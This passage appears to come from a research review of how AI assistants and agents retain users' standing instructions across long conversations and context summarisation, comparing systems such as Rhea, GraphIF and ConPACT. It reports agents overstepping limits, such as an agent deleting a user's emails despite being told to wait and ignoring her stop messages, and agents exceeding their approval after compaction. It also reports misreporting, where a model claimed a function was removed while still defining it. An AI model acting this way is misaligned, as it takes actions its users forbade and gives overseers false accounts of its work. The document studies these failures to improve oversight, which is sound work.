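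When the classifier answers YES, Rhea copies the whole message into its instruction memory. This is recognition more than extraction, because Rhea doesn't split the message into separate constraints. Copying keeps the exact wording, but it also keeps any one-off task in the same message. The classifier receives only the new message. If a user writes "do that every time", it may well answer YES, but the stored text won't show what "that" was.

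All exchanges also go into an episodic memory, which holds the user's messages as text and the model's replies in two forms, the full text and a compressed version made of eight vectors (lists of numbers that the model reads in place of words). Before each reply, Rhea scores how similar the new message is to each earlier reply. Above 0.8, it restores the whole exchange. Between 0.5 and 0.8, it supplies the user's text and the compressed reply. Below 0.5, it leaves the exchange out. The input is then

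M ⊕ S ⊕ u

where M is the instruction memory, S is the selection from the episodic memory, and u is the new message.

The main idea of the design is that the instruction memory skips the similarity test. An instruction such as "Start all responses with O" is unrelated to a question about sport, so a search for related text would leave it out when the model needs it. But Rhea also replaces the history, as the mediator does, so an instruction that the recogniser misses may disappear from the input. A developer also can't add Rhea to a commercial model through an API, because the main model needs extra training to read the compressed replies.

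### A memory that only grows

Rhea updates its instruction memory with one rule:

M_t = M_{t−1} ∪ R(u_t)

Here M_t is the memory after message t, and R(u_t) is whatever the recogniser finds in that message, which may be nothing. The union ∪ keeps everything in either set, so nothing in M_{t−1} is ever removed, as a short invented conversation shows.

| User's message | What the recogniser adds | Instruction memory afterwards |
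|---|---|---|
| "Answer in JSON from now on." | A, this message | A |
| "List three uses for vinegar." | Nothing | A |
| "From now on, answer in plain prose." | B, this message | A, B |
| "Forget the formatting rules." | C, this message, or nothing | A, B, C or A, B |

After the third message, the input begins with an instruction to use JSON and another to use prose, and at best their order indicates which one applies. The fourth message causes a worse problem. If the recogniser accepts it, the input contains the cancellation alongside the rules it cancels. If the recogniser rejects it, the cancellation is stored only in the episodic memory, and the similarity test will probably leave it out of the input for the next unrelated request. The model would then see both withdrawn rules but nothing showing that the user withdrew them.

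Rhea doesn't handle withdrawal anywhere else. Hong and colleagues list the cumulative update among their limitations and suggest a revocation mechanism for later versions. The October 2026 rewrite, which renames the system REA, keeps the same update rule and no longer mentions revocation. A tombstone like Zhu's would fix the example, but the recogniser would have to identify which entry a message cancels, and it outputs only YES or NO.

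One-off instructions that the recogniser accepts by mistake also stay in the memory permanently. The rewrite tests the recogniser on 418 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, of which the team labelled 38 as standing. The reported recall of 89% and precision of 62% mean that the recogniser found 34 of the 38 and wrongly accepted 21 of the other 380. (The December paper gave the same percentages for a set of 100 standing and 100 ordinary messages, but they can't all be true of that set.) At the IFEval error rate, a conversation of 60 ordinary messages would add about three permanent rules to the memory by mistake. Everyday chat may produce fewer errors, since IFEval prompts contain many one-off format conditions that look like standing ones.

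Hong and colleagues consider such mistakes benign. When they added one ordinary message to the instruction memory, the adherence score fell only from 8.18 to about 7.7, whereas withholding all the real instructions cut it to about 2.0. This suggests that missing an instruction does more harm than storing a false one, though the one message they added probably conflicted with nothing. A request such as "answer in French", wrongly stored as a standing instruction, would do more damage and affect every later reply.

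### What the recogniser contributes

The main tests use Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, with GPT-4 grading answers from 0 to 10. On Long-MT-Bench+, whose conversations average more than 60 turns, the model scored 6.32 with the full history and 7.36 with Rhea. It scored 6.65 with keyword retrieval of old turns, 5.03 with only the last five turns, and 1.49 with a rolling summary. On MT-Eval, which has about seven turns per conversation, Rhea raised the score from 7.77 to 8.28, and on two-turn conversations it made no real difference. These grades are for general answer quality, so they barely measure how well the model follows standing instructions.

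For those, Hong and colleagues used one part of MT-Eval and had a program check whether each reply obeyed an earlier instruction. The plain model scored 5.76, apparently out of 10, and Rhea scored 8.18. Without the instruction memory, Rhea scored 1.95, which they present as decisive evidence for keeping instructions separate. The result does show that Rhea needs the memory. But Rhea without it scored far below the plain model, so more than half of the drop from 8.18 to 1.95 is damage that Rhea's own retrieval step causes by discarding the instruction.

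A more informative variant compressed replies but had no retrieval or instruction memory, and it still scored 7.37. Two-thirds of Rhea's gain is therefore possible without recognising any instructions, which fits the earlier signs that a model's own replies pull it away from what the user asked. Rhea does not report a test of the full history with the instruction memory placed in front. The closest variant, Rhea-preserve, keeps every reply in full and scored 6.63. If it also kept the instruction memory, as its name suggests, then recognising and re-injecting instructions added less than one point, and the extra training may account for some of that.

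Perfect recognition would hardly have improved Rhea's results, which closely tracked those of a version given exactly the right instructions. The test instructions were probably easy to recognise, like the published example, "Begin all your responses in the upcoming conversation with the letter o". Most of the remaining failures therefore occurred because the model didn't follow instructions it had been given. The October rewrite shows one such failure. The user asks for every reply to begin with "r". At the fourth turn, the model writes a fundraising email that begins with "Subject:", although the rule appears word for word near the top of its input. Six turns later, with the same rule in the same place, the model follows it.

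The two versions of the Rhea paper report different response times. In the December version, Rhea took 29.08 seconds per reply on the longest conversations, compared with 27.29 for the full history. The rewritten version gives 9.39 seconds, nearly three times faster than the full history. Both versions report the same quality scores to two decimal places, but the December version describes 10,000 training conversations and an upper similarity threshold of 0.8, while the rewritten one describes 40,000 and 0.7. It is unclear which version of the system produced those scores, so I would not rely on the speed-up until someone reproduces it.

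### GraphIF: links between turns

The rewrite also describes a retrieval failure. A user asks for all the characters and locations in a story, then writes "List them in the order they appear." The earlier exchange scores below the threshold, so Rhea leaves it out, and the model lists the characters but not the locations. "Them" refers to a particular turn, which similarity doesn't reliably identify.

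*GraphIF* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) records such connections explicitly. Each turn, a user message with its reply, is a node in a graph, and labelled links connect the current turn to earlier ones, for example "global constraint imposed by turn 1". The other labels mark a message that depends on an earlier turn, modifies its content, asks for a summary of several turns, or starts a new topic.

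A language model builds the graph in a loop. It is given the new message, the history and a notebook of links found so far, and it identifies the most important kind of link still missing. A second call finds the turns at the other end of that link, and the program adds them to the notebook. The loop ends when the model outputs "Done". Unlike Rhea's classifier, this model is given the conversation around the message, so it may be able to work out what "them" or "do that every time" refers to.

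Once the model identifies a standing instruction, the program adds it to a set and links it to every later turn. GraphIF also checks the new instruction against that set, so if the user first wants every reply to begin with "A" and later with "T", the later rule replaces the earlier one. This improves on Rhea's union, but Li and colleagues describe only conflicts and updates, and give no example of a user who drops a rule without setting another.

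The program then turns the graph into text. For each link, it defines the relation, states what the relation requires of the current reply, and quotes the linked turns. The main model separately drafts a reply from the ordinary history. In a final call, the same model compares its draft with the graph text and rewrites any parts that don't meet the requirements. Re-injection therefore happens after the first draft.

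### GraphIF's gains and the weight of extraction

Li and colleagues found existing benchmarks too short, so they built two longer ones. MT-Eval* has 10 dialogues of 23 turns, and StructFlowBench* has 32 dialogues of 24 turns. GPT-4o judged the replies. The table gives the percentage of turns in which the reply satisfied every constraint.

| Base model | MT-Eval*, alone | MT-Eval*, GraphIF | StructFlowBench*, alone | StructFlowBench*, GraphIF |
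|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.3 | 77.0 | 23.0 | 69.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.5 | 80.4 | 29.3 | 70.3 |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7 | 70.4 | 23.6 | 46.7 |
| Llama-3.1-Storm-8B | 57.0 | 81.3 | 34.1 | 64.2 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3.1-8B | 44.4 | 77.0 | 47.9 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 60.7 | 87.8 | 64.7 | 81.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.8 | 79.9 | 41.9 | 77.6 |

GraphIF's gains are large, but the tests favour it. All the dialogues in a dataset share one layout, made up of the kinds of link that GraphIF looks for. In MT-Eval*, the only standing instruction appears at turn 1. In StructFlowBench*, the two standing instructions appear at turns 5 and 17, and both hold to the end. Neither dataset therefore tests the replacement rule.

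MultiChallenge is a fairer test because other researchers built it. On it, GraphIF raised the overall score of Qwen2.5-14B from 17.1% to 24.0%. The model's score for retaining instructions nearly doubled, from 18.8% to 36.2%, while its score for revising earlier versions of a text fell from 22.0% to 19.5%. I take this as the best evidence that GraphIF helps with standing instructions, though the low scores suggest that it leaves much of the problem unsolved.

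Two ablations, one for each stage, show that both the search for links and the text explaining them matter. In the first, the model had to name all the links in a single call instead of a loop. The badly built graph hurt Qwen2.5-7B, which satisfied every constraint in only 21.7% of turns on MT-Eval*, compared with 51.3% without a graph. Llama-3.1-8B lost much of its gain but, at 40.9%, stayed above its unaided score. In the second, the loop remained but the model received only the linked turns, without the explanatory text, and Qwen scored 63.5% on MT-Eval* and 31.0% on StructFlowBench*.

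Rewriting may be part of the reason, since a small model that revises without good guidance seems to spoil drafts that were already right. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own answer without a graph, cut Qwen's score on MT-Eval* to 26.5%.

Li and colleagues adapted MemoryBank, another baseline, to extract a list of constraints from the history, making it a rough version of a constraint record. With it, Qwen's score fell to 30.9% on MT-Eval* and rose to 30.0% on StructFlowBench*. MemoryBank also summarises and retrieves old exchanges, so the fall may be due to lost text rather than the list.

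Li and colleagues do not report how often the loop finds the right links. They designed the layout of every dialogue, so they could have scored the extracted graphs against it or given the model the correct graph for comparison. Without either test, we can't tell whether the remaining errors come from missed links or from the model failing to use the links it was given. The next section covers the ConPACT extractor, which addresses more directly how well a small model extracts constraints from a long history.

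GraphIF makes about five model calls per reply instead of one. On Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the average time from 3.0 to 10.9 seconds on MT-Eval* and from 7.8 to 19.6 seconds on StructFlowBench*. But Llama-3.1-8B with GraphIF beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama without it on both datasets, so for some applications the extra calls may cost less to run than a bigger model.

### DeCRIM: how much a correct list is worth

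An earlier method did include the oracle test, but only for single messages. In *LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM*, Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) have a model answer a request, split the request into a list of constraints, and pass the answer to a critic that checks it against the list. If the critic finds a violation, the model revises its answer, for up to ten rounds. All the constraints are in one request, so the method doesn't need to separate standing instructions from one-off ones.

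They varied the list and the critic separately, using Mistral 7B on RealInstruct (302 requests from real users) and on IFEval. The figures are the percentage of answers that met every constraint.

| Constraint list | Critic | RealInstruct | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 76.8 | 60.1 |
| Model's own | Same model | 75.2 | 60.1 |
| Model's own | Mistral trained as a critic | 80.5 | 60.8 |
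| Human-verified | Same model | 78.5 | 62.3 |
| Human-verified | Mistral trained as a critic | 82.4 | 64.9 |
| Human-verified | The benchmark's own scorer | 93.7 | 80.4 |

A correct list of constraints raised scores by two to four points when the critic stayed the same. Replacing the trained critic with the benchmark's scorer, using a correct list in both cases, raised them by 11 points on one test and 15 on the other. The result with the scorer is an upper bound, since the model can keep revising until its answer passes. Even so, when the constraints were stated in one message, judging the answer was a bigger problem than finding them. A long chat makes constraints harder to find without making answers easier to judge, and GraphIF uses the same small model to write the draft and judge it.

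### Requirements that nobody phrased as instructions

Both Rhea and GraphIF look for sentences that tell the model what to do, but people also say things that should shape later replies without giving an instruction. *Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions preparing for an important exam and wanting few distractions. Much later, the user asks whether to start a new TV series, and a good answer takes the exam into account. Rhea's classifier would probably have rejected the remark about the exam, because it isn't a directive about the style, format, length or language of replies.

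LoCoMo-Plus, their benchmark, tests such implicit constraints with 401 pairs, each with an early remark and a later message. The remarks concern a cause, a state of mind, a goal or a value. Language models wrote the candidates, and people kept only remarks worth remembering. The team then discarded every pair in which the remark and the message resembled each other in wording or meaning, and had people confirm that a helpful reply depended on the remark. They inserted the remaining pairs into long existing conversations, with the remark and the message far apart. A judge model marks a reply correct if it acknowledges the remark or adapts to it.

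| System | Questions about stated facts (%) | Implicit constraints (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, full history | 71.8 | 26.1 |
| GPT-4o, full history | 63.0 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4o, best of three retrieval methods | 45.3 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4o with A-Mem | 59.6 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4o with Mem0 | 57.2 | 15.8 |
| GPT-4o with SeCom | 57.5 | 14.9 |

A-Mem and SeCom are memory systems like Mem0, and all three did worse than giving GPT-4o the whole conversation. This is partly because the team removed the pairs that a similarity search would have found. That is a weaker explanation for the full-history results, because the models had the remark in their input and still ignored it about three times in four. In a separate test, scores on implicit constraints fell sharply as the conversation grew, while recall of simple facts held up.

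The low scores overstate the problem somewhat, because the benchmark measures whether the model shows that it remembers, which is broader than whether it obeys. Some of the later messages aren't requests. In one pair, a user who gave up sugary drinks after a cousin's diabetes diagnosis remarks months later that they have become a different person. A warm but general reply would count as wrong, although it breaks no constraint.

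These results date quickly. *T-Mem* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached 74.8% in June 2026, again with GPT-4o writing the answers. When the system stores a stretch of conversation, it also writes notes about future situations in which the content might matter. For example, a remark about a colleague's seafood allergy gets a note about choosing a restaurant for a team dinner. A later question about dinner then matches the note, even though it doesn't match the remark. Without the forward-looking notes based on whole scenes, the score fell to 62.3%. Several of the same researchers built the benchmark. Preparing the memory took about 970 model calls per conversation. Not every new design does this well. *PreCoMem* (2026), also with GPT-4o, reached 22.4%, barely above the score with the full history.

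T-Mem suggests that a record can cover implicit constraints if it stores each remark with the occasions for using it. But in LoCoMo-Plus, the old remark always matters to the later message, so a system would lose no points for bringing up the exam in every reply, or long after the user had passed it.

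## Keeping constraints when the history is summarised: the ConPACT extractor

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent controlled through messaging apps, to help clear out her email. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue wrote that she had told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". The same request had worked on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox OpenClaw started deleting emails and kept going after she sent messages such as "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW". Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. The OECD's incident record, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), reports the loss of hundreds of emails.

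Yue said that the large inbox had triggered compaction and that the summary had lost her instruction. This explanation is plausible but unproven. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she says that she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files but might have missed something, and that she hadn't figured that part out. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored the stop messages she sent during the deletions.

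Wang and colleagues recreated the situation using gpt-oss-120b as the agent and a simulated inbox of 460 emails, most of them from the archive of the energy company Enron. The user asks the agent to review the whole inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. The delete tool takes effect immediately, so only this instruction stops the agent from deleting emails. Whenever the agent pauses, a script replies with "Keep going" or a similar phrase, but never approves a deletion. The emails total about 157,000 tokens, and the program compacts the history when it passes 100,000.

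No session contained a deletion before compaction, but 30 of 100 did afterwards. In a matched set of 100 sessions, the program repeated the constraint once, in the first message after the summary, and 13 sessions still contained a deletion. One agent wrote its own statement resembling approval and then deleted an email. Another asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight emails.

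Each set of 100 continues the same 20 histories in five ways, so the zero before compaction comes from only 20 independent runs. The script may also have raised the 30%, because "Keep going" sounds like permission once the instruction to wait is missing from the summary. But a real user who thought the instruction still applied could easily say the same thing. In the 13 remaining sessions, the agent had received the rule but did not follow it. The reminder came only once, and the agent could then read up to another 100,000 tokens of email, so the reminder's effect may have faded.

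### How a summary loses a constraint

Compaction starts when the history H reaches a set fraction of the context window. If C(H) is the summary, the model generates its next reply from

a = M(C(H) ⊕ u)

where u is the new message, as before. Coding agents such as Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor then carry the summary forward, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026). If S₁ is the first summary and N is everything that has happened since, the second summary is

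S₂ = C(S₁ ⊕ N)

A constraint missing from S₁ therefore can't return in S₂ unless the user repeats it or the agent finds it elsewhere, such as in a file.

The summariser also has to choose what to keep before the next request arrives. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a summary as a prediction of what the session will need later. It is easy to predict that the session will need a record of progress, because the next step almost always depends on it. A prohibition matters only when the agent is about to do the forbidden thing, which may happen hours later or never. Claude Code tells the model that the summary may be out of date and where to find the full transcript, but this is only a partial safeguard, because the model has little reason to search for a rule that the summary left out.

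Summarisation prompts differ in whether they mention constraints. Anthropic's default prompt calls for anything helpful, such as the current state, next steps and lessons learned, but doesn't mention constraints. Pi's prompt, which OpenClaw uses, requires seven headed sections, including one for constraints and preferences.

### What ConPACT tests

Wang and colleagues built the ConPACT benchmark to measure how many constraints survive compaction. It uses 15 handwritten constraints, three of each type.

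| Type | What it governs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the agent may do | Draft emails but never send them |
| Information | What may appear in replies or go to tools | Never include the user's name |
| Process | How the agent reaches its answer | Search the web before answering |
| Preference | Which of several valid options to choose | Use metric units |
| Output | The form of the reply | Use bullet points only |

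Each constraint goes into 50 histories of about 100,000 tokens from each of three scenarios, which makes 750 tests per scenario. Each chat history joins about 128 real ChatGPT conversations on related topics from the WildChat collection, with 257 user messages on average. The Hermes Agent histories record an agent using tools and contain about nine user messages each. Each OpenResearcher history contains a single research question followed by a long run of searches.

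The program adds the constraint to the end of an existing user message, by default the first. The team also tried the middle message, the last message and several messages at once. They varied the wording in two ways, by adding "For the rest of this session" to state the scope and "This is an important constraint" to stress it. The main tests use only the first phrase.

To measure retention, GPT-5.4 judges whether someone reading only the compacted text could recover the constraint as a standing instruction. Its judgements matched a human annotator's on all 50 summaries in a balanced sample. To measure compliance, gpt-oss-120b receives the compacted text and a question with two options. For the email to Sarah, the options are showing a draft and sending the email.

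### How many constraints survive

The table shows the percentage of constraints that survived when the user stated them once, in the first message. GPT-5.4-mini has a larger context window, so its 300 tests per scenario used histories of 220,000 tokens.

| Compaction method | Hermes Agent | OpenResearcher | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes less useful tokens | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
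| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The 17% average retention that the paper highlights is the plain mean of these 24 numbers, so it depends heavily on which methods the team included. The two GPT-5.4-mini rows average 50%, and the other six average 6%. The Pi prompt's heading for constraints helps a great deal in two scenarios but not in WildChat, where both models kept fewer constraints with the Pi prompt than with Anthropic's. A WildChat history spans more than a hundred separate conversations, and a summariser may well treat a condition from the first as no longer applying. Few real sessions are like that, so the WildChat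 results probably understate retention for a user who stays on one project.

The length of the history matters because summaries hardly grow with it. When the history grew from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, the summaries ended up 0.84 to 1.28 times their earlier length. Far more material then has to fit in about the same space, which leaves less room for each constraint. On Hermes Agent, constraint retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the history grew. Compacting earlier would therefore help, but it would have to happen more often.

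Summaries are more likely to keep constraints that were stated later in the history. With gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt on Hermes Agent, retention was 36% for a constraint in the first message, 57% in the middle and 80% in the last. Halving the history to 50,000 tokens raised these figures to 59%, 70% and 81%. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the constraint's distance from the instruction to summarise, which comes straight after the history, so a constraint in the last message is close to it at either length.

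Repeating the constraint in several messages also helped, but the gain levelled off after about 30 repetitions. Wording had a smaller effect. With gpt-oss-120b and the Anthropic prompt, 9.1% of constraints survived without either added phrase, 18.5% with the phrase about the rest of the session, 22.0% with the phrase about importance, and still only 24.1% with both.

All of these constraints were inserted artificially, so the team also collected 126 constraints that people had written in reports of software problems. Coding agents had received these reports as tasks, and the resulting histories average 104,000 tokens. One constraint was to "just ignore the runtime errors" about sending tracing information. Retention was at most 28.6%. The team used a broader definition of a constraint for this sample. They also found the constraints by searching for keywords, mostly "don't", "never" and similar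 words, so the sample leans towards prohibitions. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that artificial insertion alone explains the losses.

### Effective retention

A raw compliance score is hard to interpret, because a model that guesses between two options is right about half the time. Wang and colleagues therefore calculate effective retention, the share of the constraint's possible effect that remains after compaction:

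E = (c_comp − c_none) / (c_top − c_none)

Here c_comp is compliance after ordinary compaction, c_none is compliance with a full history that never contained the constraint, and c_top is compliance when the program adds the constraint to the compacted text just before the question. A value of 1 means compaction did not reduce compliance, and 0 means the constraint no longer has any effect.

For gpt-oss-120b with the Anthropic prompt on Hermes Agent, the three rates are 58.5%, 46.1% and 98.3%, which gives

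E = (58.5 − 46.1) / (98.3 − 46.1) = 12.4 / 52.2 ≈ 0.24

About a quarter of the constraint's effect remains after compaction. In the same data, compliance was only 65.1% with the full, uncompacted history, which still has the constraint in its first message. Using that rate in the formula in place of c_comp gives 0.36, so most of the effect was lost before any summarising. Compliance was 33 points lower with the constraint at the start of 100,000 tokens than with it next to the question, and compaction lowered it by less than seven more. For this model, a tool that only stopped summaries from dropping constraints would solve the smaller part of the problem.

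Effective retention can be too high when few constraints survive. LLMLingua-2 kept none of the constraints on Hermes Agent but had an effective retention of 7.5%, and Qwen3-30B kept 2.1% but scored 14.1%. This happens because compaction shortens the text and apparently changes how the model guesses, so small differences in effective retention mean little. A baseline that used the compacted text of a history without the constraint would remove this effect.

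When the correct constraint comes right before the question, the model nearly always chooses the right option, with c_top between 93.5% and 99.7% across all methods and scenarios. This is close to an oracle test, and it suggests that a system that finds the constraint and puts it there would recover most of the loss.

### The extractor

The extractor leaves the summariser unchanged and keeps a record of constraints, called the registry, outside the history. After each user message, a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, receives that message, the assistant's previous reply and the current registry. The previous reply lets the model work out what "that" refers to in "do that going forward", which Rhea's classifier can't do. The model receives the registry so that it doesn't list the same constraint twice.

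The prompt tells the model that most messages contain no lasting constraint and that an empty list is the normal answer. For each candidate, the model considers whether the instruction would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. It discards the candidate if the answer is unclear. It also leaves out conditions on the current task, one-off corrections, local formatting requests and background facts. For each remaining constraint, it writes one sentence stating the rule and quotes a few words of the message as evidence. The program appends the result to the registry R. When compaction happens, it places R after the summary:

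a = M(C(H) ⊕ R ⊕ u)

The model so looks for a constraint in one message instead of in 100,000 tokens, and the finished entry never passes through the summariser. The extractor needs no training, and developers can add it to an existing system without changing the main model.

The registry contained the inserted constraint in 90.3% of tests on WildChat, 93.7% on Hermes Agent and 95.1% on OpenResearcher. Compliance was between 93.4% and 96.3%. Of the five constraint types, the extractor found preferences most often (97.1%). It found action constraints, such as Yue's instruction to wait before acting, least often (88.2% overall and 82.7% on WildChat).

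Processing took 0.03 seconds per history on OpenResearcher, where each history has one user message, and 12.93 seconds on WildChat, or about 0.05 seconds per message. This speed suggests that the team processed many messages in parallel. A single user might wait longer, although an application could run the extractor while the main model is replying.

Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler fix, adding two sentences to Anthropic's prompt that told the summariser to preserve every session-level constraint and state each one explicitly. Without this instruction, gpt-oss-120b retained 1.3% of constraints on WildChat and Qwen3-30B retained 3.3%. With it, the better of the two retained 37.6%, but the extractor kept more than twice as many.

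### What the extractor's scores leave out

The retention score counts only the constraints that the extractor finds, so a registry that copied every user message word for word would score 100%. The paper reports no rate of false extractions. In a WildChat history, even one false entry per 50 messages would add about five unwanted rules to the one the team had inserted. The cautious prompt should reduce false entries, but it also makes the extractor more likely to miss constraints that users phrase loosely.

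The test constraints are easier to recognise than many real ones because they use phrases like "for the rest of this session", which make it fairly clear that an instruction should persist. The team did not run the extractor on the 126 natural constraints, where such phrases are probably rare, or on the simulated inbox, which would have shown whether the extractor prevents deletions.

Its test for persistence also excludes constraints that apply to only one kind of output. The shop owner's ban on mentioning price doesn't cover her question about couriers, so an extractor that followed its prompt would probably discard the ban. The registry has no field for an entry's scope.

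The compliance figures come from two-option questions that end by asking which behaviour is correct "given your instructions". This wording prompts the model to look for a relevant rule, whereas an agent gets no such hint mid-task. The two-option format also understates the effect of extraction errors, because a model that never received the constraint still picks the right answer about half the time. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern of loss when they repeated their main compaction tests with free-form replies and tool use, and with three other models, but they did not include the extractor in those tests.

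Like Rhea's instruction memory, the registry only grows, so constraints that the user has withdrawn or replaced stay in it. ConPACT can't expose this weakness, because it inserts only one constraint per history. Two of its constraints would conflict if they appeared in the same history, because one requires the agent to make changes without asking for confirmation and the other requires it to show each planned change and wait.

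The model also receives the registry only at compaction. In the compliance test, the question comes immediately afterwards, so the constraint is in the best possible position. In use, the agent continues from the summary, and the registry gets further away with every turn until the context fills up again. By then, compliance might fall towards the 59% to 71% measured when the constraint was at the start of a full, uncompacted history. A developer could avoid this by adding the registry to every user message, but that would use more tokens, and the model might learn to ignore it.

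### Putting a known rule back

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tests what an agent does when a rule survives or disappears. It covers seven models and nine rules for office agents, such as not emailing anyone outside the company or not spending more than $100 without approval. After a long stretch of other work, the user makes a request that would break the rule, and a program checks the agent's next action. No agent broke a rule when it had the full history, but after compaction agents did so in 30% of tests.

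Chen then used three judge models to check 81 of the summaries for the rule. Agents never broke the rule in the 18 cases where it remained in the summary, but broke it in 40% of the 63 cases where it was missing. Violations of rules specific to one company rose from 0% to 50%, while violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, rose by only six percentage points. Models tend to follow such norms without an instruction, so omitting them from the summary matters less.

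The choice of summariser mattered. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of tests when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's, with 15 tests in each case. This helps explain the wide spread in ConPACT's retention figures, since a model can look obedient simply because its summaries keep the rules.

Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, stores the rule outside the history and re-injects it word for word after every compaction. This added about 47 tokens and brought violations back to 0% for all seven models. It didn't make the agents overcautious, since they completed 99% of similar but permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full history. Placing the relevant rule among 15 irrelevant ones did no harm, so a registry with a few false entries may still work if they don't conflict with the true ones.

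Chen does not measure how accurately a program can extract rules from a conversation, so these results are best read as a test with an oracle record. The tests also present the forbidden request soon after restating the rule, whereas the inbox agent had many steps after its one reminder in which it could go wrong. This may be why restating the rule worked less well for the inbox agent. Chen also tested different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

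Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, found an equally sharp contrast in tasks with longer sequences of actions. In one task, the agent may prepare to return a website to an earlier version but must wait for the release owner's approval before doing so. They wrote one summary that kept such limits and another that left them out. Across five models, agents exceeded their authority in none of the 100 runs with the limits and in 87 of the 100 runs without them. Runs with the full history also had no violations, which suggests that summarising does little harm if the summary keeps the limits.

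Ying and colleagues got the 87% figure by deliberately removing the limits in four tasks where this had already caused many violations, so it is not an estimate of how often agents misbehave after ordinary compaction. Across all ten tasks in the same series, the rate was 62%. In a separate set of six tasks, agents that could take a forbidden action did so in 9% of runs even though the limits were in their input.

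### Frontier coding agents and real sessions

ConPACT relies mostly on small or older models. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied stronger ones during long programming tasks. It examined summaries from OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. The first message sets three rules: the agent must not copy the original, must not use the internet, and must write its own implementation. OpenCode's summarising prompt asks for user constraints that should persist.

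The first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93, and the thirtieth 2.65. Some of this rise may come from a change in which models produced the summaries. GPT-5.3-Codex, which dropped the most rules, compacted its history far more often than Claude Opus 4.6 at the lowest threshold, so it probably produced a larger share of the later summaries.

| Model | Rules missing per summary, out of 3 | Summaries missing all three |
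|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between programmers and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model extracted 269 constraints that were still in force at compaction, and a judge model checked whether the next summary included each one. The summaries kept 81% of the constraints. They dropped 6.2% of feature requirements (what to build), but 35.9% of process instructions (how to work) and 36.8% of scope exclusions (what to leave alone).

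The reason seems to be that an agent can recover much of a feature requirement from the code it has already written. It can infer from a half-built login page that the user wanted a login page, but not that the user wanted to review each step. The sixfold ratio is imprecise because the sample contained only 39 process instructions, of which the summaries lost 14. With a second judge model, the measured overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%, but process instructions and scope exclusions were still at much greater risk than feature requirements.

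Summaries kept 81% of constraints in these sessions, compared with 17% in ConPACT. More than a third of the constraints in these sessions were feature requirements, which summaries rarely lose and which ConPACT's main tests leave out. But the summaries still kept about 64% of process instructions and scope exclusions, well above the 28.6% maximum for ConPACT's natural constraints. Different models wrote the summaries, and Chen's results suggest that this could account for much of the gap. Developers should therefore measure retention for the summariser they use instead of assuming either average.

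Agents broke rules more often when the summary had dropped them, but the differences could easily be due to chance. On ProgramBench, agents broke a rule in 0.6% of cases where the latest summary had dropped it and 0.3% of cases where the summary had kept it. In the real sessions, they violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again, compared with 26 of 137 preserved ones. In 10 of the 12 ProgramBench runs where Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule, it had already done so before the first compaction, so a faulty summary couldn't have been the cause.

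These results are compatible with the much larger effects that Chen and Ying's team found, because those experiments always gave the agent a chance to break the missing rule. In the real sessions, half of the dropped constraints never became relevant again. Most losses may therefore go unnoticed, while a few, such as a lost instruction to wait before deleting email, do serious damage.

Salle and colleagues compared the ordinary summary with four alternatives: removing old tool results, removing the model's earlier reasoning, having a smaller model write the summary, and saving the full history to a file and telling the agent where to find it. None of them reliably improved task scores, and some lowered certain models' scores by up to 20 points. The team did not compare how many rules survived under each method, so it is unknown whether any agent used the saved history to recover a rule that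 its summary had lost.

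## Recording withdrawn requirements: the ReBIND ledger

Rhea's instruction memory and ConPACT's registry keep every constraint they accept, including those the user later cancels. Zhu designed ReBIND, which appeared in August 2026, to exclude cancelled constraints from the model's input. ReBIND records each withdrawal in a ledger. Before the model answers, a program writes the constraints still in force into a new prompt that replaces the conversation.

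Zhu's tests use small Python programs. The user asks for a solution to a short problem, requests several helper functions (which may be left empty) in later messages, and finally withdraws the request for one of them. In one run, an 8-billion-parameter model still defined the withdrawn function, `helper_check`, with the comment "This was removed as per the latest instruction". In another, it defined the withdrawn `verify_bounds`, described it in the code as no longer needed, and wrote in its closing message that the function had been removed.

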